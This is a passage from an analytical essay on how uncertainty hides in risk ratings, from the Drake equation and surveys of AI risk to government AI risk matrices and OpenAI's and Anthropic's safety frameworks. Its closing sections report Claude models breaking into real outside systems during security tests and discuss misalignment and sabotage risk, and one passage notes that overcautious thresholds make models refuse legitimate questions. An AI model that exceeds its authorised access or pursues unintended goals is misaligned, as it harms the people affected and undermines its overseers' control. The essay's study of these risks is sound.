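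Nordhaus (2010), also an economist, replied that the theorem holds only when the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk each have a particular structure. For an AI risk rating, the most obvious limit is that only a finite number of people can be hurt. Expected harm is then finite, but it may depend mainly on how bad the worst outcome is and how likely the assessor thinks it is. Weitzman had begun to answer such criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The basic idea is enough to show that a middle rating can be badly misleading, even if the expected loss is finite.

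### When most of the distribution lies below the mean

So far, uncertainty has made the middle look too low, but it can also make a central estimate look too high. The clearest example comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Many published estimates are large, yet astronomers have found no other civilizations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

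Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their simplified model, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the chance of it having none would be less than 1 in 10⁴³.

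They then repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, and the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average number of stars with life is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But the median is about 9, and in about 82% of cases the expected number is below 100. One very small factor can make the whole product tiny, and no other factor can make up for it because none can exceed 0.2.

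With more realistic ranges for the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues found a mean of 27 million civilizations, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that the expected number was below one. Most of the uncertainty came from how easily life begins, which they treated as unknown over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Reporting only the mean would give almost everyone a false idea of how many civilizations are likely to exist.

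Bates applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for an essay contest in 2022. The essay used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which AI causes a catastrophe only if every step in a series happens. For instance, developers must have strong reasons to build powerful systems, and the systems must be hard to align with human intentions. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the typical answers for each step gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

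Bates then combined randomly chosen answers to each question 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the combinations and very high in a few. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, and Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

Readers raised several objections on the forum where the essay appeared, including one about the type of average. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and so gives great weight to very low estimates. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.7%. The ordinary mean matters for decisions. Suppose a game is equally likely to give you a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and you don't know which you have. Your overall chance of winning is the ordinary mean, 25%, so a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking. You would refuse it if you used the geometric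 mean of odds, which is about 9%.

The essay's own figures support this. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the combinations, and these combinations alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the entire headline estimate. Bates answered that both averages leave out important information and that the shape of the distribution was the main point.

Another objection was that the steps are not independent. If one expert gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 99% chance, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, as if each expert's answers were unrelated to one another, the mean falls to 2.6%. Bates called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI. In the survey, the ordinary mean was about 17% when each respondent's answers stayed together and about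 10% when the computer mixed them.

Other readers questioned the model's structure. It assumes that everything must go wrong before a catastrophe happens, so each extra uncertain step lowers the estimated risk. In a model where several things must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, extra steps would tend to raise it. Bates agreed that the structure needed its own analysis. The headline estimate was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising from 1.6% to about 7% after Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

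The chance of an empty galaxy depends on 100 billion stars that share the same unknown factors. If life is far rarer than the best guess, it is rare around all of them, so uncertainty about the factors greatly raises the chance that the galaxy is empty. For one star, the chance of life in the simplified model is one in a billion whether the factors are known or not. Humanity's case is like that of the single star, because it has one planet, and the chance of a catastrophe there is the ordinary mean of the possible risks. The argument about the galaxy therefore gives no reason to use a number below that mean when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

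Bates's case for looking at the distribution is stronger for deciding what to find out. In a reply to one critic, Bates compared AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that one careless electrician worked in the neighbourhood. Houses this electrician wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have about a 1% chance. An owner who knows only the 10% figure has no reason to ask who did the wiring. After hearing from the builder, the owner should find out, because the wiring needs replacing at once if the careless electrician did it, and almost nothing needs doing otherwise.

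### Keeping the probabilities and changing the summary

A precise Bayesian, someone who gives every event an exact probability, can accept these calculations without giving up probabilities. Equal weights on five levels give both an expected harm of 2,222 and a mean rating of 3, and on this view the mistake is to report the 3. Sandberg and colleagues take a similar position on the Drake equation. They argue that using a single best guess for a factor implies complete certainty about it, and that a probability distribution should replace the guess.

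This reply works well for the problem of the mean, because a developer who has all five probabilities can calculate the expected harm. It works less well for the problem of equal weights, because it leaves open where someone with no information should get the 20%. If that figure comes from the number of boxes on the form, a full distribution will make it look better supported than it is.

A Bayesian can answer that nobody is completely ignorant. Even an assessor who has never studied a risk knows something about how often new technologies have caused disasters, or how many safeguards would have to fail. They can start from that knowledge instead of equal weights and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. This is good advice, and it means the middle shouldn't be the automatic choice. But two reasonable people may choose different comparisons and start with very different probabilities.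 Their estimates should move closer together when there is plenty of evidence. There is little evidence about the most extreme AI risks, so their final estimates may still depend mostly on their starting ones. This is why critics of precise probabilities would use a range.

### When a middle rating does no harm

The difference between a mean rating and expected harm depends on how steeply harm rises from level to level. If the levels stand for delays of one to five days, and each extra day does the same harm, all three distributions have the same expected harm, and a 3 describes it correctly. If the harm doubles with each level, the expected harm is about 1.6 times as high for the even distribution as for the concentrated one, and about 2.1 times as high for the split one. An organization could often tolerate an error of that size, but not one of 22 or 50 times.

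A middle rating is also harmless when a better one would lead to the same action. For example, a safeguard that costs almost nothing may be worth having whatever the rating. An assessor may also use the ratings only to decide which risks to study next. If everything rated 3 or above is investigated thoroughly, a risk rated 3 out of ignorance goes to people who can find out more, which is what an assessor with no view should want.

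Knight's point that errors partly cancel over many judgements applies when an organization rates many small, unrelated risks on a scale that doesn't rise steeply. A company that rates a hundred minor software faults can reasonably give the unfamiliar ones a 3 and correct the ratings as reports come in.

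## Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines how likely something is and how bad it would be into one rating. Many organisations use matrices because they are quick to fill in and easy to read. But an assessor can fill one in with guesses as easily as with evidence. On the Australian government's grid for AI projects, an assessor who knows neither the likelihood nor the consequence and picks the middle of both scales gets a rating of Medium.

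### How the Australian grid works

Australian federal agencies assess their AI projects with a form called the AI impact assessment tool. The current version dates from December 2025, when the government also published the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). By 15 December 2026, agencies must begin assessing new projects that the government's AI policy covers, and by 30 April 2027 they must deal with existing projects they have not yet assessed.

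The tool replaced a 2024 pilot draft. The grid below comes from that draft, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*. All cell counts in this section refer to this grid. The current tool has the same five levels of consequence and three ratings. The main difference is that assessors now rate the risk before any new safeguards are added, whereas in the pilot they took planned safeguards into account.

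| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |

An assessor picks a likelihood and a consequence for one category of risk, such as harm to people, businesses or the environment, and reads the rating from the grid. Suppose a chatbot is likely to give some people wrong advice, with minor effects. The grid gives a rating of Medium, where the Likely row meets the Minor column. The assessor repeats this for eight categories, and the highest rating becomes the rating for the whole project. The approving officer can end the assessment there if every category is Low, but a single Medium or High rating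 requires completing the rest of the form.

Eleven of the 25 cells are Medium, eight are High and six are Low. Two of the Medium cells are at opposite corners, where Almost certain meets Insignificant and where Rare meets Severe. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, insignificant harm means glitches that do no real damage, while severe harm includes bankruptcies across the business sector and irreversible damage to ecosystems. A system that glitches every day therefore gets the same rating as one with a slight chance of causing an economic disaster.

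### Filling in the grid without knowing

An assessor who doesn't know one or both inputs to a risk matrix can give each missing input the middle value on its scale. The rating depends on what the assessor does know.

| What the assessor knows | Possible ratings | Rating with unknown inputs in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low, Medium or High | Medium |
| The event is unlikely | Low, Medium or High | Medium |
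| The event is rare | Low or Medium | Low |
| The consequence would be moderate | Low, Medium or High | Medium |
| The consequence would be severe | Medium or High | High |

When the assessor knows that the consequence would be severe, guessing the likelihood does little damage, because four of the five likelihoods give a rating of High. Guessing the consequence of a rare event is more worrying. An assessor who has no idea how bad the event would be, and writes Moderate, gets a rating of Low. If the other categories are also Low, the project can skip the full assessment. Even an assessor who is sure that the consequence would be severe can't get above Medium for a rare event.

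An assessor may guess that an event is "Rare" because it has never happened, even though a new technology has had little time to produce examples. Ignorance can therefore appear on this grid as Low as well as Medium.

### Why Medium covers so much

The best-known critique of risk matrices, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), compares their ratings with likelihood multiplied by severity. It showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Matrices can give very different risks the same rating, which is known as range compression, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

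The Australian grid has both problems. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 in five equal steps. A risk in the Likely row and the Moderate column has a likelihood between 0.6 and 0.8 and a severity between 0.4 and 0.6, so their product is between 0.24 and 0.48. Across all cells, the product ranges from 0 to 0.16 for Low, 0 to 0.48 for Medium and 0.16 to 1 for High.

Low and High don't overlap, but Medium covers all of Low and a good part of High. From the ratings alone, a reader can be certain which of two hazards is the greater risk only when one is Low and the other is High. If hazards are spread evenly over the 25 cells, this applies to about 15% of pairs. In another 35%, both hazards have the same rating. In the remaining half, one is Medium and the other isn't, so the order is uncertain.

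Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, gives the geometric reason. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks of equal size lie on a curve. A likelihood of 0.2 with a severity of 0.8 gives the same product as 0.4 with 0.4, or 0.8 with 0.2. The cells of a matrix have straight edges, so no colouring can follow the curve.

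Cox therefore started from the weaker requirement that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The lowest row of a matrix covers rare events, including those with likelihoods close to zero, so every cell in it contains some tiny risks and none can have the top rating. The Australian limit of Medium for rare events follows from this requirement. Cox's full set of rules, which also restrict how ratings may change from cell to cell, is less cautious than the Australian grid because it would give the whole lowest row the bottom rating, even for the most severe consequences.

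Recolouring the cells can't solve this problem. Splitting the Rare row into several rows, each ten times less likely than the last, would help more, because only the last row would contain likelihoods near zero. But it would only help assessors who can tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance.

### Rare catastrophes

Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more severe hazards tend to be less likely.

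A risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss would. Suppose a matrix has two levels on each scale, divided at 0.5, and rates a hazard Low if it is below 0.5 on both scales and Medium if it is above 0.5 on just one. If risk is likelihood times severity, and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard, then every Low hazard is a larger risk than every Medium one. For example, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated Low, and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated Medium, but its risk is only 0.035.

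Lists of AI risks are likely to have this pattern. Chatbots often make small mistakes, while a disaster that kills thousands of people would be far less common. A list that includes both will run roughly from Almost certain and Insignificant to Rare and Severe. On the Australian grid, all five cells along that line are Medium.

Multiplying scores doesn't fix this. In the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), available to public-sector teams since September, assessors score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A likelihood of 1 means less than 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table below uses the middle of each band and assumes that harm grows tenfold with each impact level, as in the earlier calculation of expected harm.

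| Likelihood | Consequence | Harm | Expected harm | Australian rating | UK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (90%) | Insignificant | 1 | 0.9 | Medium | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Likely (65%) | Minor | 10 | 6.5 | Medium | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Possible (35%) | Moderate | 100 | 35 | Medium | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Unlikely (12.5%) | Major | 1,000 | 125 | Medium | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Rare (2.5%) | Severe | 10,000 | 250 | Medium | 1 × 5 = 5 |

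The rare catastrophe has about 280 times the expected harm of the everyday glitch, but both score 5. The UK scores rank four of the ten pairs correctly and four incorrectly, and tie on the other two, so they do no better than chance. The highest score goes to the risk in the middle of both scales, which is also where an assessor with no view would place a risk.

The figure of 2.5% for the rare catastrophe is doubtful, because anything below 5% gets a likelihood score of 1, whether the chance is one in 25 or one in a million. The expected harm is 400 at one in 25 and 0.01 at one in a million. The score is 5 in both cases, so it may greatly understate or overstate the risk.

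### Multiplying ordinal scores

Multiplication also treats ordinal scores as amounts, so renumbering a level can change which risk ranks higher. If the UK government renumbered its top level of impact from 5 to 10, the rare catastrophe would score 10 and move ahead of the moderate risk at 9, with no change in the evidence. The likelihood scores correspond to percentages, but the percentages don't rise in proportion to the scores either. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while the chance may rise from one in a million to one in ten.

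Adding a third factor makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a developer scores each hazard from 1 to 4 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. The product ranges from 1 to 64, but only 16 of those values can occur, so the scale is less precise than it looks. A hazard with the maximum severity and the minimum on the other two factors scores 4, half as much as a hazard rated 2 on all three. A four-level scale also has no middle value, so someone with no view has to lean low or high. Choosing 2 for every factor gives 8, and choosing 3 gives 27.

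### The case for matrices

Cox's figure of less than 10% applies to hazards chosen at random, but many organisations only need to separate serious risks from trivial ones, which the Australian grid can do. With the UK likelihood bands and tenfold steps in harm, no Low risk has an expected harm above 5 and no High risk has one below 80, while a Medium risk can have one anywhere from almost 0 to 500. If the inputs are sound, a reader can learn a good deal from a Low or High rating but very little from a Medium.

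Some engineers avoid multiplication altogether. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected that likelihood and impact are probability distributions and shouldn't be multiplied as if they were single numbers. His programme defined the five levels of each scale in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion, and a board gathered evidence before placing a risk on the grid. The blog's author agreed that crewed spaceflight justifies the effort, but thought rougher methods might suit other projects. Precise definitions make it harder to choose a level without knowing anything about the risk, but Alleman's comment is one engineer's account of good practice, not a test of it.

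AI assessors have less precise definitions to work with. The Australian table describes moderate discrimination as "moderate levels of discrimination" that cause noticeable harm, so two people could easily disagree about what counts. Cox argued that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. An assessor has to choose one column even for a data leak that might affect ten people or a million.

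When Cox wrote, there was little evidence on whether risk matrices improve decisions. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how the state of New South Wales has since replaced likelihood-versus-impact ratings for AI with questions about a system's purpose and design. Uses that involve health, safety or fundamental rights, or that could cause irreversible harm, count as high-risk by default, so assessors don't have to guess how likely the harm is.

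CSIRO tested the new method on more than 2,400 AI use cases, including 20 reference cases with known risk levels, and found that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. The reference cases showed whether the method gave the expected ratings, but not whether those ratings predicted harm. CSIRO does not describe a side-by-side comparison with a matrix.

### What official guidance tells assessors to do

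Under the *Inherent risk assessment* from Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency, assessors who are uncertain or disagree about a rating must choose the higher one. Someone who knows nothing about a risk should therefore write High, because all three ratings are possible. A panel split between Low and High should also write High, whereas averaging would give Medium.

However, the rule applies to the final rating, and an assessor may forget the uncertainty before reaching it. Someone who guesses Possible and Moderate finds a single cell marked Medium, so there is nothing to round up. To apply the rule properly, they would have to check the other cells that might be right. The rule also can't raise a risk above Medium if the assessor is confident that it is rare, even if they have little evidence for that.

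The Australian Capital Territory government drafted the opposite rule in its *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft*. Project teams that can't answer a question treat it as "midrange risk" if the project goes ahead. They must also start with a pilot, watch closely for harm and set up controls. A medium rating sends a project to an advisory group, so the midrange rating does prompt a review. But it makes an unanswered question look the same as a risk that the team has studied and found moderate.

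The UK Government puts more emphasis on reducing the ignorance. It acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data and recommends combining past records, model tests, expert judgement and trials. When a risk could have several outcomes, teams may use either a weighted impact score or the highest impact score, and the choice can greatly change the risk score. Suppose an event has a likelihood score of 3 and, if it happens, a 95% chance of negligible impact (scored 1) and a 5% chance of catastrophic impact (scored 5). The weighted impact is 1.2, which gives a risk score of 3.6. Using the highest impact gives 15.

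As Ziosi and colleagues explain, IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, includes matrices but doesn't require a single value for each risk. An organisation can use a probability distribution instead, or ask experts for estimates when records are sparse. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to set out why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and where people will use it. The answers can narrow the range of plausible ratings, but organisations still have to decide what to record when the range remains wide. Ziosi and colleagues found a lack of specific guidance on presenting estimates for frontier AI so that they are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty.

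### The cost of always rounding up

Rounding up makes sense when missing a serious risk costs much more than examining a minor one. Suppose extra oversight costs $50,000 and would prevent a $2 million loss if the risk really is High. Rounding up then saves money on average whenever the chance that the risk is High exceeds 2.5%. A mistaken High is also easier to find than a mistaken Low, because the closer look it prompts can show that it was unnecessary, whereas a project rated Low in every category may get no closer look until something about it changes.

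In the Australian system, an agency must complete the full assessment if a project is rated Medium rather than Low. If the rating is High, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires the agency to put the project under a board or senior executive, whereas at Medium it only has to consider doing so. If the agency decides to deploy a High-rated system, it must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least once a year.

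Rounding uncertain ratings up to High can affect many projects because the highest of the eight category ratings applies to the whole project. If each category has a 10% chance of being uncertain enough to round up, and the categories are independent, 57% of projects will be rated High for that reason alone. Boards would then have less time for the projects with the strongest evidence of danger. Useful projects could also stall, and the UK Government already regards fear of unknown risks as a significant barrier to adopting AI.

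Rounding up also gives teams a reason to hide uncertainty. A team that wants to avoid the extra duties can call a risk "possible" and "moderate", and a reviewer will struggle to prove otherwise. Requiring evidence for a Medium rating as well as a High one would make it harder to hide uncertainty this way.

Even when assessors follow the rule honestly, it makes High ambiguous instead of Medium. One risk rated High may need a study to find out how large it is, while another needs a safeguard straight away. The Digital Transformation Agency asks assessors to document their assumptions and evidence, so a reviewer who reads the explanation can tell the two apart. Someone who sees only the rating can't, unless the uncertain risk is entered as a range such as "Low to High".

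## AI developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly use capability thresholds instead of risk matrices to decide which safeguards a model needs. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. A threshold has no middle rating, because a model is either above or below it. But tests often fail to show which, and the developer still has to decide whether to add the safeguards.

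### How a capability threshold works

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then describe the abilities it would need. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

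Testers can't ask a novice to build a weapon, so they measure related skills, such as whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores along with other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outsiders. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

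Capability tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and users may later find better ones. OpenAI therefore regards the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Who has to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can treat the model as below the threshold until someone shows that it is above, which puts the burden of proof on people who suspect danger. If the developer treats the model as above the threshold until someone shows that it is below, the burden falls on whoever wants to release it without the extra safeguards. The developer can also give the model a separate status, such as "not ruled out". Doubt is then enough to trigger some safeguards, while others require proof that the model is above the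 threshold.

This choice can matter more than the test result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are above a threshold, and a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The test flags 310 models, of which 240 are above the threshold. It passes 690 models, of which 60 are above the threshold.

| Test result | Chance that the model is above the threshold | If the developer needs 90% certainty to treat it as above | If the developer needs 95% certainty to treat it as below |
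|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77% | Below | Above |
| Passed | 9% | Below | Above |

Under either rule, the developer takes the same action whatever the test finds. A test that flagged 95% of the models above the threshold would help a cautious developer, because a model that passed would have only a 2% chance of being above it. With a separate status, the developer could also use the weaker test's result, perhaps by applying full safeguards to flagged models and closer monitoring to the rest.

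The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake could do, as it does when assessors round up on a risk matrix. A model may help someone build a weapon if its developer wrongly treats it as below the threshold, while one wrongly treated as above may refuse legitimate questions from biologists or reach customers months late. Requiring proof of safety also works less well as models improve. If developers can rarely prove that a new model lacks an ability, they will treat almost every new model as above the threshold, which will then no longer help them tell models apart. A separate status for uncertain cases prevents this, but a developer could leave a model there indefinitely to avoid the stricter safeguards.

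### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

OpenAI's first framework, adopted in December 2023, had middle ratings (OpenAI, 2023). Staff rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. They gave each model one rating before safeguards and another after. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

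In OpenAI's safety framework, a medium rating had a specific meaning. For persuasion, it meant that a model could write content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. But OpenAI called its risk levels speculative because the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk was so new. An assessor who was torn between medium and high and chose medium would have cleared the model for release.

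The rating after safeguards also combined a model's capabilities with the effectiveness of its safeguards. One model could be rated medium because it had little dangerous ability, and another because it had a lot but refused to use it. If someone found a way around the refusals, only the second model would become more dangerous. The 2025 framework separates the two by requiring one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

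That version, from April 2025, also dropped Low and Medium and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI's stated reason, in its change log, was that the two lower levels were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This reason is practical and unrelated to unknowns hidden in the ratings. It is also consistent with the 2023 rules, which allowed the release of models rated below High, whether Low or Medium. The new framework kept that threshold.

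OpenAI had introduced the low and medium levels partly to help it get ahead of growing threats. A move from low to medium could have warned outsiders that a model was getting closer to the High threshold. Without those levels, a model far below the threshold has the same status as one just below it, so readers have to look at the test results to tell them apart.

### Acting on what OpenAI can't rule out

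In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools, as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same precaution the next month for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

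In both cases, OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself. But "High" now covers both models shown to have crossed the threshold and models that may not have. The Australian rule of rounding up has the same drawback. OpenAI reduced the problem by publishing its reason, but readers may not see it if someone copies only the word "High" into a table.

A year later, OpenAI faced the same question about its Critical threshold. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its announcement on preliminary tests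 and expert assessments, and was still testing the model.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. For Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, monitored the model's actions in training and testing, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It did not announce a general halt. In practice, the model therefore had a separate status, with more restrictions than a High model but fewer than under a full halt.

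This approach let outsiders know about the doubt within a day of OpenAI's conclusion. If OpenAI had waited for a final rating, Astra might have looked like any other High model in the meantime. But the company chose the restrictions itself and set no date for a decision. Someone who thinks developers should have to prove safety could reasonably object that a possibly Critical model should face the same halt as a Critical one.

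### Anthropic's thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. Its policy at the time was to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 without the new safeguards because it could still show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

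By February 2026, Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for automating AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

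Anthropic dealt with doubt differently in the two cases. It treated Opus 4 as above a threshold, but it classed Opus 4.6 as below one and voluntarily did much of the work that crossing it would have required. The second approach gives outsiders an argument to examine, which is often more useful than a verdict, but the official classification then rests on judgements that Anthropic itself considered too subjective.

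Two weeks after that statement, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that every frontier developer whose models reach a threshold make "a strong argument" that they won't cause catastrophic harm. This puts the burden of proof on developers. But Anthropic does not commit to following all of the policy's recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics can answer that a burden of proof has little force if a developer may continue without meeting it.

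The policy's threshold for automated research also uses different standards of proof. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double the rate expected without significant help from AI. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, but need only find it "plausible" that automation is largely responsible. Without this lower standard, the company could always point to other possible causes, such as more staff or computing power, and the threshold might never apply.

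### Ratings with the doubt written in

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, taking safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave four ratings.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
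| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

In the last rating, Anthropic gives an estimate and states how unsure it is, so a reader can see that more research might change the answer considerably. But within a page, in the summary below the table, Anthropic omits this uncertainty. It says only that the risks are low for each threat, and uses this to argue that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks.

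Only the rating for automated research had no qualification. Anthropic's main reason was that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate the work. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and listed a lack of analytical rigour among the problems.

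METR's finding concerns the argument for the "very low" rating, and the rating could be correct even if that argument is weak. Whether the rating should change depends on who has the burden of proof. "Very low" can stand if critics have to show that the risk is higher. But if Anthropic has to show that the risk is very low, the rating should change to something like "not established" until the company has a better argument.

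A rating can also be wrong because of a gap that nobody has noticed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic downgraded one of its February verdicts in August. In February, the company had listed classifiers among its protections against known kinds of weapons. It later disclosed that, between May 2025 and April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations through its human feedback platforms, where contractors test and rate models. Stating the uncertainty more carefully would have helped only if the statement had allowed for safeguards that weren't working as intended.

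### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, changed gradually before August. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating was almost the same. In a later assessment, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for previous models.

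In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It still thought its arguments supported "very low", but chose the higher rating to reflect increased uncertainty. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic had begun disclosing cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

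The structure of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) helps explain why doubt could matter so much. One of its main claims is that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four narrower claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", each on different grounds, such as experience with earlier models. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 50%, and each of the four grounds alone would lower it to 20%. If the grounds are independent, together they lower the estimate to about 0.4%. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could stay near 20%, or even higher. A surprising incident can make people doubt such an assumption without showing that it is false.

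Raising the rating was a reasonable response to that doubt. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1%. An assessor's arguments support 0.1%, but the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the arguments are wrong and the true figure is 5%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, which is closer to "low". Anthropic also explained the change, so readers of the full report could see both its original estimate and the adjustment.

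A rating of "low" now combines the estimate with the doubt about it, as a rounded-up High does on the Australian grid. Readers can't distinguish it from the "low" that an assessor with strong evidence of a 0.6% chance would write.

Ratings also become harder to compare over time. If a future report returns to "very low", the models may have become safer, or Anthropic may have learned more about models that were always that safe. It is also unclear how much doubt should raise a rating by one level, or whether more doubt should raise it by two. Anthropic had avoided these problems in February when it wrote "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" about new weapons. On misalignment, "very low on our arguments, but with increased uncertainty" would have kept the estimate of risk separate from the uncertainty about it, although hurried readers might have noticed only "very low".

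### A low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

Anthropic was also less sure about automated research in August. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities, according to a passage Axios quoted about Model 2, an unreleased model. This happens when models get nearly everything right, leaving better models no room to score higher. Anthropic had expected the problem in February, when it said it hoped to develop new methods as its existing tests reached their limits.

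METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, both provided by Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

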